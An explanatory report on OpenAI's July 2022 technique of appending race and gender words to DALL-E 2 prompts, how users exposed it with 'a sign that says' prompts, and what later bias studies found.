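# DALL-E 2's July 2022 bias fix and the words OpenAI added to users' prompts

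## Bias in DALL-E 2 and the fix announced in July 2022

DALL-E 2 is a text-to-image model, which produces images from written descriptions. The American company OpenAI built it and opened it to a small group of users in April 2022. Michigan Public (2022) reported that a user typed a request, known as a prompt, and four images appeared seconds later. Pictures of people often showed demographic bias, a skew in gender, skin colour, age or other group traits. On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make these pictures more diverse, but did not explain how it worked. Users soon found signs that the system was adding words such as "black" and "female" to their prompts, and OpenAI then confirmed this to journalists.

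Much of the bias starts with underspecified prompts, which leave open details that the image must show. The prompt "a firefighter" gives no gender or race, but a realistic picture has to show a particular person. Everyday requests for pictures of people are usually underspecified, and the model fills in the missing details from patterns in its training images. If most of the firefighters in those images were men, most of the firefighters in the output will probably be men too.

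### From prompt to image

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of DALL-E 2. The design builds on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model with one encoder for text and another for images. These turn captions and pictures into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space where a caption lies close to the pictures it fits.

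DALL-E 2 first uses CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into a text embedding. A second network, the prior, uses the prompt and that embedding to produce an image embedding, which is roughly a compressed description of a picture that would fit the prompt. The decoder, a diffusion model, then turns the image embedding into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Two more networks enlarge the picture, first to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side.

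With y for the prompt, z for the image embedding and x for the finished image, Ramesh and colleagues write the whole process as

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

The first factor is the decoder and the second is the prior, and both depend on the prompt, y. Training fixes how the networks respond to a prompt, but whoever controls the prompt determines which distribution of images the system draws from. If "a firefighter" becomes "a female firefighter", the same networks will produce a different range of pictures. A company that wants different pictures can therefore retrain the model, which is slow and expensive, or change the prompt before it reaches the model.

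The prior and the decoder both involve chance, so one prompt yields four different pictures, but those pictures don't necessarily show different kinds of people. Ramesh and colleagues tested for diversity by showing people two grids of sixteen images made from the same caption and asking which grid was more varied. The judges chose their best version over GLIDE, OpenAI's previous text-to-image model, about 70% of the time. But the captions came from a general collection of photographs, the judges were rating visual variety of any kind, and nobody counted men and women. The paper has only one sentence on demographic bias, which says that researchers still needed to study how the new design changed the biases a model learns from its data.

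The paper also documents a weakness in spelling. When Ramesh and colleagues asked for a sign that says "deep learning", the lettering came out garbled. They suspected that the CLIP embedding does not encode spelling precisely, and that splitting captions into word fragments made the problem worse. Evidence that consists of words on signs therefore calls for some caution.

### What OpenAI admitted in April

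OpenAI knew about the bias before the public saw the model. In February 2022 it invited 23 outside researchers to "red team" the system, or look for flaws and vulnerabilities before release, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's external red teaming of major releases to DALL-E 2. One of the researchers' main suggestions was to restrict the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. At first only about 400 people had access, including OpenAI employees, board members and hand-picked academics and creatives, and they could use the images only for non-commercial purposes.

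"Risks and Limitations", a document by Pamela Mishkin and four OpenAI colleagues, accompanied the preview. Its opening lines, reproduced in the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI), present initial findings on the model's risks and on measures against them. In *No quick fix*, written for NBC News, Traylor quoted their admission that the model's "outputs sometimes reinforce societal stereotypes". In OpenAI's own examples, the caption "a builder" produced only men and "a flight attendant" produced only women. Vox reprinted the document's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants as examples of gender and racial bias. A handful of chosen examples can show that the bias existed, but not how often it appeared in ordinary use.

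Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that "no one has a great, foolproof answer" to bias. He said much of the work for the time being was being "transparent and upfront with users about the remaining limitations". That is a reasonable position for a company that cannot yet fix a problem, and it is also a standard for judging the July announcement.

Brundage gave two reasons for releasing the model anyway. He said that real users would reveal problems nobody could predict, and that some of OpenAI's researchers wanted to release it because they saw competitors catching up. Vox was not persuaded by the first reason because many of the problems were already well known.

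In the meantime, OpenAI tried to limit the effects of these biases by asking early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces, and to flag problematic results. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May, and that the company was about to admit up to 1,000 new people a week. Jang believed the request had been effective in limiting harm. It may have been, but only by reducing how many people saw the images, not by changing what the images showed. Such a request also gets harder to maintain as the number of users grows.

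### Reweighting the training data

The first remedy that OpenAI explained in detail dealt with a problem the company itself had caused. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a technical post OpenAI published on 28 June 2022, describes how it prepared the hundreds of millions of captioned internet images that the model learned from. OpenAI had filtered out violent and sexual images before training. It set the filters to catch nearly everything objectionable, so most of the roughly 5% of the dataset they removed was harmless.

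To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data, and gave both the prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost exclusively men. OpenAI suspected two causes. The original data might show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so a filter for sexual content would remove more images of women, even if the data held about as many women as men. The filters themselves might also be biased.

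OpenAI checked this at scale by counting selected keywords in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%, which made "woman" about 8.5% rarer relative to "man" (0.86 divided by 0.94 is about 0.915). This shift across the whole dataset is modest compared with the drastic change in the CEO pictures. The drop may have been larger for some kinds of image than for others, or the model may have exaggerated it. OpenAI gave no counts for the CEO test, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

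The correction was to reweight the training data, which makes some images count more than others and so changes what the model learns. OpenAI explained this with the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining images are cats. Counting each remaining dog image twice in training restores the balance.

Real images do not come sorted into two kinds, so OpenAI trained a classifier to look at an image and estimate whether it came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with even odds at the start. Each image in the filtered set then received the weight

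P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being "unfiltered", the probability of "filtered" is 0.2 and the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Such images are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each one left after filtering counts as four. The formula also works for the pets. Dogs and cats each make up half of the unfiltered data, but dogs make up a third of the filtered data and cats two thirds. Dogs therefore get a weight of 1.5 and cats 0.75, so each dog image counts twice as much as each cat image.

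OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak so that it would pick up the broad categories of images that the filters had made less common. A powerful classifier might instead have learned to imitate the filters image by image.

The method worked on its own terms. After OpenAI retrained the filtered model with the weights, its behaviour came much closer to that of the unfiltered model on the biased examples. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" differed from the unfiltered data by only about 1% either way. OpenAI acknowledged that keyword counts are a proxy for the bias it cared about. (For the later DALL-E 3 it changed the broad filters themselves, partly to reduce bias against images of women, according to OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card*.)

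However, the reweighting aimed to match the unfiltered model, which already produced more male CEOs than female ones, so even perfect reweighting would have left that bias in place. OpenAI said it wanted to keep filtering from making the bias worse, and called the bias already in the original data a difficult problem "beyond the scope" of the post.

### The announcement of 18 July

Three weeks later, OpenAI turned to that remaining bias. ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* reproduces its tweet, dated 18 July 2022. In the accompanying post, OpenAI wrote that a new technique would make images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied the technique "at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter".

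The phrase "system level" was the only clue to the method. The system includes the model, content filters, monitoring and anything else that handles a prompt before the model receives it. A reader who knew how DALL-E 2 worked could guess that OpenAI had left the model alone and changed something around it, perhaps the prompt. OpenAI did not confirm or rule this out in the post. Although it had printed the formula in June, this time it did not say which groups the technique covered, in what proportions, how often it acted, or whether users could see it or switch it off.

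OpenAI offered only one number as evidence. It wrote that, in an internal evaluation, users were "12x more likely" to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds once the technique was in place. It did not give the baseline, the sample size or the wording of the question, or explain who these users were. The figures below are invented, and every row is consistent with the "12x" claim.

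| Invented case | Said "diverse" before | Said "diverse" after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 12 |
| B | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 960 of 1,000 (96%) | 12 |
| C | 1 of 50 (2%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 12 |

In case A, 88% of the answers are still "no". In case B, the technique has nearly solved the problem. In case C, the ratio would have been 6 if one more person had said "diverse" before the change.

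If "12x" compares two shares, at most one answer in twelve (8.3%) was "diverse" before the fix, because a share cannot exceed 100%. That fits the all-male images of builders. But people also use "more likely" for odds, and a rise from 50% to about 92% is a twelvefold increase in odds.

The question's wording could matter more than any of this. A set of pictures would pass more easily if people were asked "Does anyone in these four pictures differ in background from the rest?" than if they were asked "Do these pictures resemble the world's population?" OpenAI's result was about whether people saw diverse backgrounds in the images, but its headline claim was about the world's population. People can see much more diversity in a set of pictures that is still far from resembling that population. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, had told Vox that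 spring that the industry had no standard way to measure such bias.

A bare ratio is also easy to garble. In AI Magazine's *AI artist paints a poor picture* (2022) it turned into a rise of 1,200% in how many images showed the world's diversity acceptably. OpenAI had reported how likely people were to give a certain answer, which is a different quantity from the number of acceptable images. (Twelve times as many would in any case be an increase of 1,100%.)

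Two days after the announcement, DALL-E 2 became a paid product. In *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), dated 20 July, OpenAI said it would invite a million people from its waiting list over the coming weeks. Users received 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy another 115 for $15. Each credit produced four images from a prompt. Users could now sell their images, and some were already planning children's books and newsletters. In its section on reducing bias, OpenAI repeated the sentence about the diversity of the world's population, with "CEO" as the new example. It left out the 12x figure and added nothing about how the technique worked.

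## How users discovered the added words

OpenAI's announcement did not explain the method, so users had to work it out themselves. Many had been making pictures for weeks and could compare new results with old ones. On 18 July 2022, the day of the announcement, the data scientist Max Woolf posted a thread about images that now matched their prompts less well. Added words could cause this, because DALL-E 2 has to fit everything in the prompt into one picture, and an extra word can weaken the effect of the ones the user chose. But a change to the model could also cause it, so worse pictures alone don't show which method OpenAI used.

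Users on OpenAI's developer forum also discussed a claim from Reddit in the thread *DALLE - OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse*. One poster doubted it at first, then pointed to an album of images for the prompt "Mario as a real Italian man", in which the requested ethnicity had apparently changed. The poster had also noticed that the ethnicity of some characters in their storyboards seemed random. The last activity in the discussion was on 18 July, according to a list of related topics under a later forum thread, cdonvd0s's *DALLE3 highly biases characters wearing hijabs?* (2023), so the suspicion spread within a day.

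The forum post *Would pay to use the original DALL-E 2, not the downgraded one* compares older and newer pictures in more detail. Its author suspected that OpenAI had weakened the model, was adding phrases such as "black man" or "white woman" to the end of prompts, or both. For a picture of a woman at a pinball machine, the author typed "Asian woman" to stop the system from adding its own words. The result was still disappointing. The author could not tell whether the cause was the new wording, hidden words or a weaker model, and admitted that nobody could verify a downgrade.

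### Words on the signs

The technologist and blogger Andy Baio tried the prompt "a sign that spells", with nothing after it, which could make a hidden word visible in the image. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) also dates this experiment to 18 July. The system returned pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio had asked for none of these words, and concluded that OpenAI was adding gender and race terms to only some prompts.

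Another user, Richard Zhang, tried three such prompts, called sign tests in this report, and got signs reading "BLACK", "FEMALE" and "BLACK MALE". The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* printed further examples from two users it identified only as "Benjamin" and "Richard". Benjamin had typed "person holding a sign that says", and Richard, who may be Zhang, had typed "pixel art of a person holding a text sign that says". Words for race or gender appeared only occasionally, and they described the person holding the sign. Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, explained the method on TikTok in August.

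To see how a sign test works, take the prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and suppose that the system adds "black".

1. The prompt describes a person but gives no race or gender, so it meets the condition in OpenAI's announcement.
2. The system attaches the word to the end, and DALL-E 2 receives "a person holding a sign that says black".
3. Nothing in that text marks "black" as an addition, so the model processes it like any other word.
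4. The word now stands where a caption would give the text of the sign, and the decoder draws its letters there.

With an ordinary prompt, the added word doesn't appear as text in the image. If the system adds "Black" to "a photo of a teacher", an example from The Daily Beast, the word describes the teacher, and the user sees a Black teacher. In a sign test, the prompt ends with an unfinished sentence, so the added word becomes the text to write on the sign.

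This works only if the added word comes last. Had the system changed the prompt to "a black person holding a sign that says", the sign would still have had no text. The readable signs therefore also suggest that, at least in those cases, the system added the words to the end of the prompt.

DALL-E 2 was poor at keeping a description attached to one object, which could explain why the words on the signs matched the people holding them. In *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, Swimmer963 (2022) reported, after what was probably dozens of hours of testing that spring, that a request for a girl with pink hair was likely to produce pink walls or pink clothes too. In the same way, the word "black" in "a sign that says black" could appear on the sign and also change the person behind it, even though the phrase, read literally, gives no information about the person.

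### Whether the model could have produced the words itself

DALL-E 2 was so bad at spelling that a readable word in an image needed explaining. The machine-learning researcher Jamie Simon pointed out that the model rarely drew coherent words that were not in the prompt. Before the fix, Swimmer963 had similarly found that it mostly drew recognisable letters in a vaguely English order and got words right only by coincidence, except for "STOP" on a stop sign.

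Some invented numbers show how much a single sign could prove. Suppose that the unaltered model draws a readable race or gender word in 1 of every 1,000 sign tests, and that with added words the figure is 1 in 20. Such a sign is then 50 times as likely if the system adds words:

(1/20) / (1/1,000) = 50

Someone who began with even odds that OpenAI was rewriting prompts should now put the odds at 50 to 1, or about 98%. This assumes that the tester ran one test and would have reported any result. If users made 5,000 images and posted only the striking ones, the unaltered model would still have produced about five of those, compared with about 250 if words were added. To judge a collection of screenshots, a reader needs to know how many attempts produced nothing striking, and "occasionally" gives only a rough idea of that number.

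There was also some evidence that the text in DALL-E 2's images could be related to their subject even when it was unreadable. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked the model for pictures containing text and used the resulting gibberish as new prompts. From "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" they obtained "Vicootes", which then produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced birds. Gibberish from a picture of two whales talking about food produced pictures of seafood.

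This suggests an explanation for the signs that doesn't require any added words. DALL-E 2 has to give the person some appearance. If it made the person a black woman, that might have influenced the lettering, just as the subject of food had influenced the whales' subtitles.

However, the paper's results only weakly support this explanation. Daras and Dimakis called their study very preliminary and said that the method did not always work. Another phrase, which seemed to mean bugs, produced bugs or pests in only about half of the images. They suspected that the strings happened to lie close to real words in CLIP's embedding space, which would not mean that the model could write those words. The strings were also gibberish, whereas the signs carried ordinary English. Leakage from the picture should also have produced words for other visible things, such as hats, coats or streets. The reported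 words were about race and gender, the two traits in OpenAI's announcement, although users looking for such words were also more likely to post them.

A more serious objection is that DALL-E 2 might have written "black" unprompted if it was trained on many photographs of "Black Lives Matter" signs. Photographs of people holding signs often come from protests, and judging by the stop sign, the model could learn a word as part of an object's appearance. This could account for some of the signs with "black" on them, but it is much less convincing for "FEMALE" or "BLACK MALE", which read more like entries on a form than slogans.

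Running the same unfinished prompt many times before and after 18 July would have helped separate these explanations by showing whether the words began appearing with the fix. A second check would have been a prompt such as "a white man holding a sign that says", which specifies both race and gender, so the system should have had no reason to add anything. Even without these controls, the wording and timing made prompt rewriting by far the most likely explanation.

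### What the signs left open

Users could see individual added words but not the list they came from. A word that never appeared on a sign might have been missing from the list, rarely added, or hard for the model to draw. The words that did appear are also uncertain, because DALL-E 2 often got the letters of a word roughly right but arranged them wrongly, as Offert and Phan note. "Africa", for example, may have been an attempt at "African".

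The signs also could not show how often the system added words. Let f be the share of prompts that receive an added word, and r the chance that the model then draws it legibly. Leaving aside words that the model produces unaided, the share of images with a readable word is

f × r

If 10% of images show a legible added word, the system could be adding a word to every prompt and the model drawing one in ten legibly, or the system could be adding a word to one prompt in five and the model drawing half of them legibly. Isolated screenshots also don't show whether the system picked one word for a whole request or a separate one for each of the four images. One word for all four would give users variety between requests but little within each set.

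What triggered the additions is even harder to work out. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applies to a prompt "describing a person", but "a sign that spells" doesn't describe one. The people in Baio's pictures don't settle the question, because adding "woman" could itself have put a woman in the image. Perhaps the system checked only for race and gender terms, or perhaps it did check whether the prompt described a person and made a mistake.

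The announcement's phrase "does not specify race or gender" could mean prompts that leave out both, or prompts that leave out either one. The system would leave a prompt for a female firefighter alone under the first reading but might add a race term under the second. "Mario as a real Italian man" gives a gender and a nationality, so if the system did alter that prompt, it may not have counted "Italian" as a race. But DALL-E 2's pictures varied even when the prompt stayed the same, so an album of odd-looking Marios is much weaker evidence of added words than a picture of a sign with one of those words on it.

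### OpenAI's replies

Journalists soon asked OpenAI about the users' suspicion. In late July, the company gave NBC News only a general answer for Traylor's article, but it told the magazine New Scientist that it modified underspecified prompts "with weights based on the world's population". This confirmed that the system changed the prompt and gave a first clue to how it chose the words.

OpenAI's phrase most naturally suggests that the system drew terms at random, in proportion to each group's share of the world's population. About six in ten people live in Asia and fewer than two in ten in Africa, so terms for Asian people should have appeared much more often than terms for African people. The few published signs can't be used to test this, because users chose which ones to post. The phrase also doesn't specify how OpenAI divided the world's population into groups, and a continent is not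 the same as a race.

Population weights do not guarantee pictures that match the population, either. Suppose that w is a group's share of the weights, b is its share of the pictures when the system adds nothing, and f is again the share of prompts that receive added words. If the model always follows an added word, the group's final share of the pictures is

f × w + (1 − f) × b

In another example with invented numbers, the unaltered model shows women in 10% of its pictures of CEOs, the system adds a gender term to half of the prompts, and the weights make half of those terms female. Women would then appear in 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30, or 30%, of the pictures. To reach 50%, the system would have to add a gender term to every prompt. Baio concluded that only some prompts received added words, which would limit how close the fix could come to OpenAI's stated aim.

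A plainer confirmation came on 28 September, when OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone. It had more than 1.5 million users making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). The Verge's *OpenAI's image generator DALL-E is available for anyone to use immediately* reported that the system invisibly inserted phrases like "Black man" and "Asian woman" into prompts that gave no gender or ethnicity, and OpenAI confirmed that it used this method. These phrases combine a race term and a gender term, as Zhang's "BLACK MALE" sign had in July. The Verge added that some users were getting unwanted images that did not match their instructions, which was close to what Woolf had noticed on the first day.

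The statement to New Scientist came about two months before this confirmation, which some later accounts treat as OpenAI's first. Many people seem to have missed the earlier admission. The Daily Beast, writing after the summer, still described the added words as something users had inferred from clues, and called them the solution OpenAI was "likely using".

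## The dispute over secrecy and fairness, and what tests found

Critics objected to the added words for different reasons. Some complained that OpenAI had kept its method quiet, some wanted the picture they had asked for, and others thought the fix left the real problem unsolved. Answering one of these complaints might not answer the others. Publishing the full list of words in July 2022, for instance, would have ended the secrecy, but OpenAI would still have been adding words to users' prompts.

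### Secrecy

Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research centre, argued in New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) that the lack of transparency made it hard for the public to judge how good such models are and how much bias they have picked up from the internet. Without openness, she said, "there's always going to be speculation" about a company's methods. The week of sign tests supports her point. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the non-profit institute Data & Society, told Traylor that these systems could be safe and fair only with "maximalist transparency about how they are governed".

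In OpenAI's defence, it never hid that the fix existed. Readers of the July announcement could work out that the fix should not apply to prompts that named both a race and a gender, and a spokesperson soon told New Scientist about the population weights.

That was enough for a user who wanted to avoid the technique, but checking it properly would have required the details missing from the announcement and a way to compare pictures with and without the added words. OpenAI refused to give New Scientist access to DALL-E 2 to run its own tests. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, complained that they did not know which areas OpenAI's "guardrails" covered or what notion of fairness they were based on.

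Companies often keep safeguards secret so that people cannot get around them, which makes sense for a filter against violent images. It is a poor excuse for hiding the words added to DALL-E 2 prompts, because OpenAI had published the condition that let users avoid them. OpenAI openly described DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting in 2023, so the method evidently did not depend on secrecy.

### Control over the picture

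The user who started the forum thread *DALLE* objected mainly to the lack of consent. The user wrote that people sometimes choose their wording very carefully, even searching common datasets for terms that give accurate results, and that hidden words could spoil that work. The user expected the damage to be worse once programmers could build DALL-E 2 into their own software.

The best reply is that the system has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) points out that any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture shows. "A woman eating breakfast beside her pet" doesn't specify the food or the animal, and people in different countries will imagine different ones. If a user types "a boss" and gets four white men because the training images were skewed, the user didn't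 choose white men either.

Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways to handle ambiguous prompts. In "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture leaves open whatever the prompt leaves open, for example by showing a stick figure, a blurred face or a person seen from behind. In "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a set of pictures that covers the possible readings, so "a boss" produces many different people. The researchers expect the second approach to be more practical when a system can return several images, as DALL-E 2 did.

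OpenAI's fix was a crude form of the diverse option. But Hutchinson and colleagues say that under either option, the output should still include whatever the user did specify. By that standard, OpenAI could add a gender to "a firefighter", but it should not have changed the ethnicity of "a real Italian man" or let an added word displace other details in the prompt.

The reply also depends on treating each prompt in isolation. Someone drawing a storyboard may type "the detective" forty times and mean the same person each time. The prompt doesn't give the detective's race, but the user has already decided it, so a varied set of detectives is wrong. The need to fill in missing details justifies filling them in, but not without telling users. OpenAI could have helped these users by showing the final prompt beside the pictures or by offering an off switch.

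### Which population to match

Hutchinson and colleagues left open which range of possibilities a diverse set should cover. OpenAI chose the world's population but did not explain why it preferred this to the population of the user's country or the people who do a given job.

The share of women in a system's pictures of workers can depend heavily on whether it matches labour statistics or the world's population. *Stable Bias*, a 2023 study by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, ranked 146 occupations by the share of women in US labour statistics. In the fifth of occupations with the lowest shares, women held 7.5% of the jobs on average. If a system matched those figures, about 7 or 8 of every 100 such workers in its pictures would be women, compared with about 50 if it matched the world's population.

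Many people think the lower figure is the accurate one. Casey Fiesler told The Daily Beast that commenters on her videos always ask why AI should not reflect reality, and she answered, "what's wrong with reflecting a better world than what we have?" Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, used US labour figures as a benchmark but warned that a model which matches them is not necessarily fair, because the real workforce reflects bias too. The labour figures also cover only the US.

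Weighting by world population has its own problem, because few pictures are meant to show the whole world. Most people live in Asia, so if the weights worked as OpenAI said, users in Lagos and Oslo who asked for "a teacher" would both have got mostly Asian teachers. Local weights would suit both users better, but the system would then have to guess where the scene takes place. OpenAI may have chosen world figures partly for simplicity, since one list of words serves every user and every job.

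Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, argue that no single target is right and that users should choose one and state it. In their system a language model looks up figures for the prompt, such as the racial make-up of US doctors, and records its sources and its confidence. For a prompt like "a happy person", which has no reliable statistics, the system falls back on equal shares of six skin types. It then writes versions of the prompt in the chosen proportions. Where the target is a set of skin tones, Nizam and Davis measure the error as

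Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is a group's share of the pictures and qᵢ is its share of the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the people in a set of pictures have light skin, 30% medium and 10% dark. Against a target of equal thirds, the error is 0.071 + 0.001 + 0.054, or about 0.13. Against a local target of 60, 30 and 10%, it is zero. The pictures are the same in both cases, so a claim that they are "fair" means little until someone names the target. OpenAI did name one in July 2022, but it published no measurement against it.

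### Fixing the user or the model

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that the update was "a sticking plaster" that made the model seem less biased. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington similarly told Traylor that OpenAI appeared to have made a superficial repair without addressing the underlying issue. Woolf thought that only retraining the entire model would fix the bias, and that this could not happen quickly.

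These critics agree that the fix was shallow, but they might not agree on a deeper one. Woolf proposes a technical remedy, while Wachter traces the problem to the culture that produced the training data, so even a retrained model would not solve it. She is probably right about society, but no image generator could meet that standard.

Offert and Phan write that OpenAI's technique "did not fix the model but the user". In their view, OpenAI treated the model as a complete picture of visual culture and corrected people's requests instead of the model. They also reject the usual description of the problem as bias, if that means a statistical error. They argue that the model was accurately reproducing the whiteness that has long dominated Western images, and that the hidden words concealed this. They consider the fix primarily self-serving because it coincided with the product's commercial launch.

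The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because a company about to admit a million users has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing pictures but also has more people to protect from them. OpenAI had already adjusted the model itself by reweighting its training data, though only to undo the effect of its own filters, and it told Traylor that it was researching "best practices for adjusting training data". But Offert and Phan are right that the July technique changed only the request, and they accept that a user comparing pictures from before and after 18 July would have seen a real improvement.

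Fiesler agreed that "at a very technical level, it's a band-aid" and that the bias was still inside the system, but she preferred the fix to getting only white men. "The output is what matters," she said. "You don't see the rest of it." She compared the question to debates about representation in other media, where people care about seeing themselves.

This is a good argument for someone looking at a picture of a CEO, but it does not help where there is no prompt to add words to. Naik and Nushi note that developers can also use a model's embeddings for other tasks, such as classifying images, and any bias in the embeddings would carry over. The argument also depends on the pictures having improved, which researchers can test.

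### Tests in late 2022

Bianchi and colleagues mostly studied Stable Diffusion, a rival model whose components are publicly documented, but they also tested DALL-E 2. When their prompts named an occupation, DALL-E 2 produced images of people with a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features. They attributed this to OpenAI's guardrails.

Other prompts still produced stereotypes. "An African man standing next to a house" produced simpler and more worn-down houses than the same prompt with "American". When Bianchi and colleagues asked for an African man and an American man together, the house was in good condition. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled people seemed to be listening to someone else lead. This didn't happen when "blonde" replaced "disabled". "A happy couple" produced what appeared to be a man and a woman.

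OpenAI's technique could not have prevented most of this. "An African man" already gives a gender and arguably a race, and adding a word about the man would not have changed the damaged roof on his house. The examples show that the fix was narrow and did not deal with stereotypes in general. Bianchi and colleagues picked striking cases from the first page of results and gave no counts, so the examples can't be used to judge how common the stereotypes were.

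*A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) compared three image generators: DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. In October 2022 the researchers made 408 images with each system. They made 24 with the prompt "portrait of a person" and 12 for each trait word they added, such as "powerful", "poor" or "friendly". All three researchers rated every image for gender, skin colour and age, and they averaged their ratings.

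DALL-E 2 showed a more even mix of lighter- and darker-skinned people than its two rivals did. But most of them were men, whether the trait in the prompt was flattering or not, and most looked young. The word "poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men in all three systems, so a stereotype got through even on race, which the fix was supposed to handle. Fraser and colleagues called their results preliminary because the samples were small and the prompts were very similar. They also agreed with one another less often about skin colour than about gender, partly because the lighting in the images varied.

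The surplus of men is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's population weights. Either the system added nothing to many of these prompts, as Baio had concluded, or the added word often had no effect on the image.

### Tests through the programming interface

On 3 November 2022 OpenAI opened an API that lets other companies' software request images directly. Studies that used it found much less diversity.

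Naik and Nushi collected 50 images for each prompt and paid three workers to label each one. For "person", 70% of the people were men and at least 70% were white. None were East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern. In 72% of the occupations they tested, DALL-E 2's images showed no Black people. The share of women was within five percentage points of the US labour figure in only 8 of 43 occupations. Almost none of the chief executives were women, although OpenAI had used "CEO" as one of its examples in July.

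Luccioni and colleagues got similar results in 2023. They ran captioning software on generated pictures of people in various occupations. Of the DALL-E 2 captions that mentioned a gender, about 20% mentioned women, compared with 38% and 33% for two versions of Stable Diffusion. Women's average share of the same occupations in US labour data was 47%.

They also grouped the pictures by visual similarity and measured how many fell into groups typical of prompts containing the word "woman". This measure is indirect, but it shows how results varied by occupation.

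| Occupations, by share of women in the US | Women in US workforce | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 6.0% | 32.2% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 21.6% | 54.3% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 56.3% | 83.0% |

These figures more likely mean that the API did not add the words than that the fix failed badly. Women made up 1.4% of the pictures. If half of the added gender words were female and the model always followed them, the system added a gender to at most 2.8% of the prompts (0.014 divided by 0.5), even if the unaltered model never drew a woman. Naik and Nushi's 50 pictures of a "person" also included no East or Southeast Asian people, which is just as hard to reconcile with weights from the world's population.

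In *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), OpenAI mentioned built-in filters for hate symbols and gore but did not say whether the diversity technique applied. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledged that they could not control for hidden changes to their prompts, or even be sure that they were using the same model from one day to the next. Fraser and colleagues made their images before the API opened to the public, so they presumably used the website, and the phrase "first page of results" suggests that Bianchi and colleagues did too. If only the website used the technique, that would explain why Bianchi and colleagues saw varied people in occupation pictures while Naik and Nushi saw so little variety. The dates also allow for the possibility that OpenAI changed the model or dropped the technique between late 2022 and the later tests.

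MIT Technology Review's *See how biased AI image models are for yourself with these new tools* (2023) treated the interactive tools Luccioni's team had built as proof of how limited the companies' fixes were. If the API bypassed the added words, the tools mostly showed what DALL-E 2 did without them. That would still be a problem, because people using apps that relied on the API would have seen the earlier bias, and by Fiesler's standard that output matters as much as the website's.

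### Separating the fix from the model

Comparisons between DALL-E 2 and its rivals cannot isolate the effect of the fix, because the systems had different training data, filters and designs. DALL-E 2 might have shown a wider range of skin colours than Midjourney even without the added words. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to run the same prompts through the same model with and without those words.

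Naik and Nushi came close to such a test by adding the words themselves. They asked DALL-E 2 for people such as a "female security guard" or a "black mail carrier" and used software to classify the results. The words usually worked, but at least 5% of the "female" security guards and custodians were men, and at least 9% of the "black" mail carriers were white. Pictures also tended to look less like real photographs when the requested gender was the one DALL-E 2 rarely showed for that job. Most of the "female announcers" appeared to be East Asian, so adding "female" corrected a gender skew but introduced a racial one. These results are the best evidence for the critics who called the fix superficial, because they show the model's biases affecting the pictures even when the prompt names the right group.

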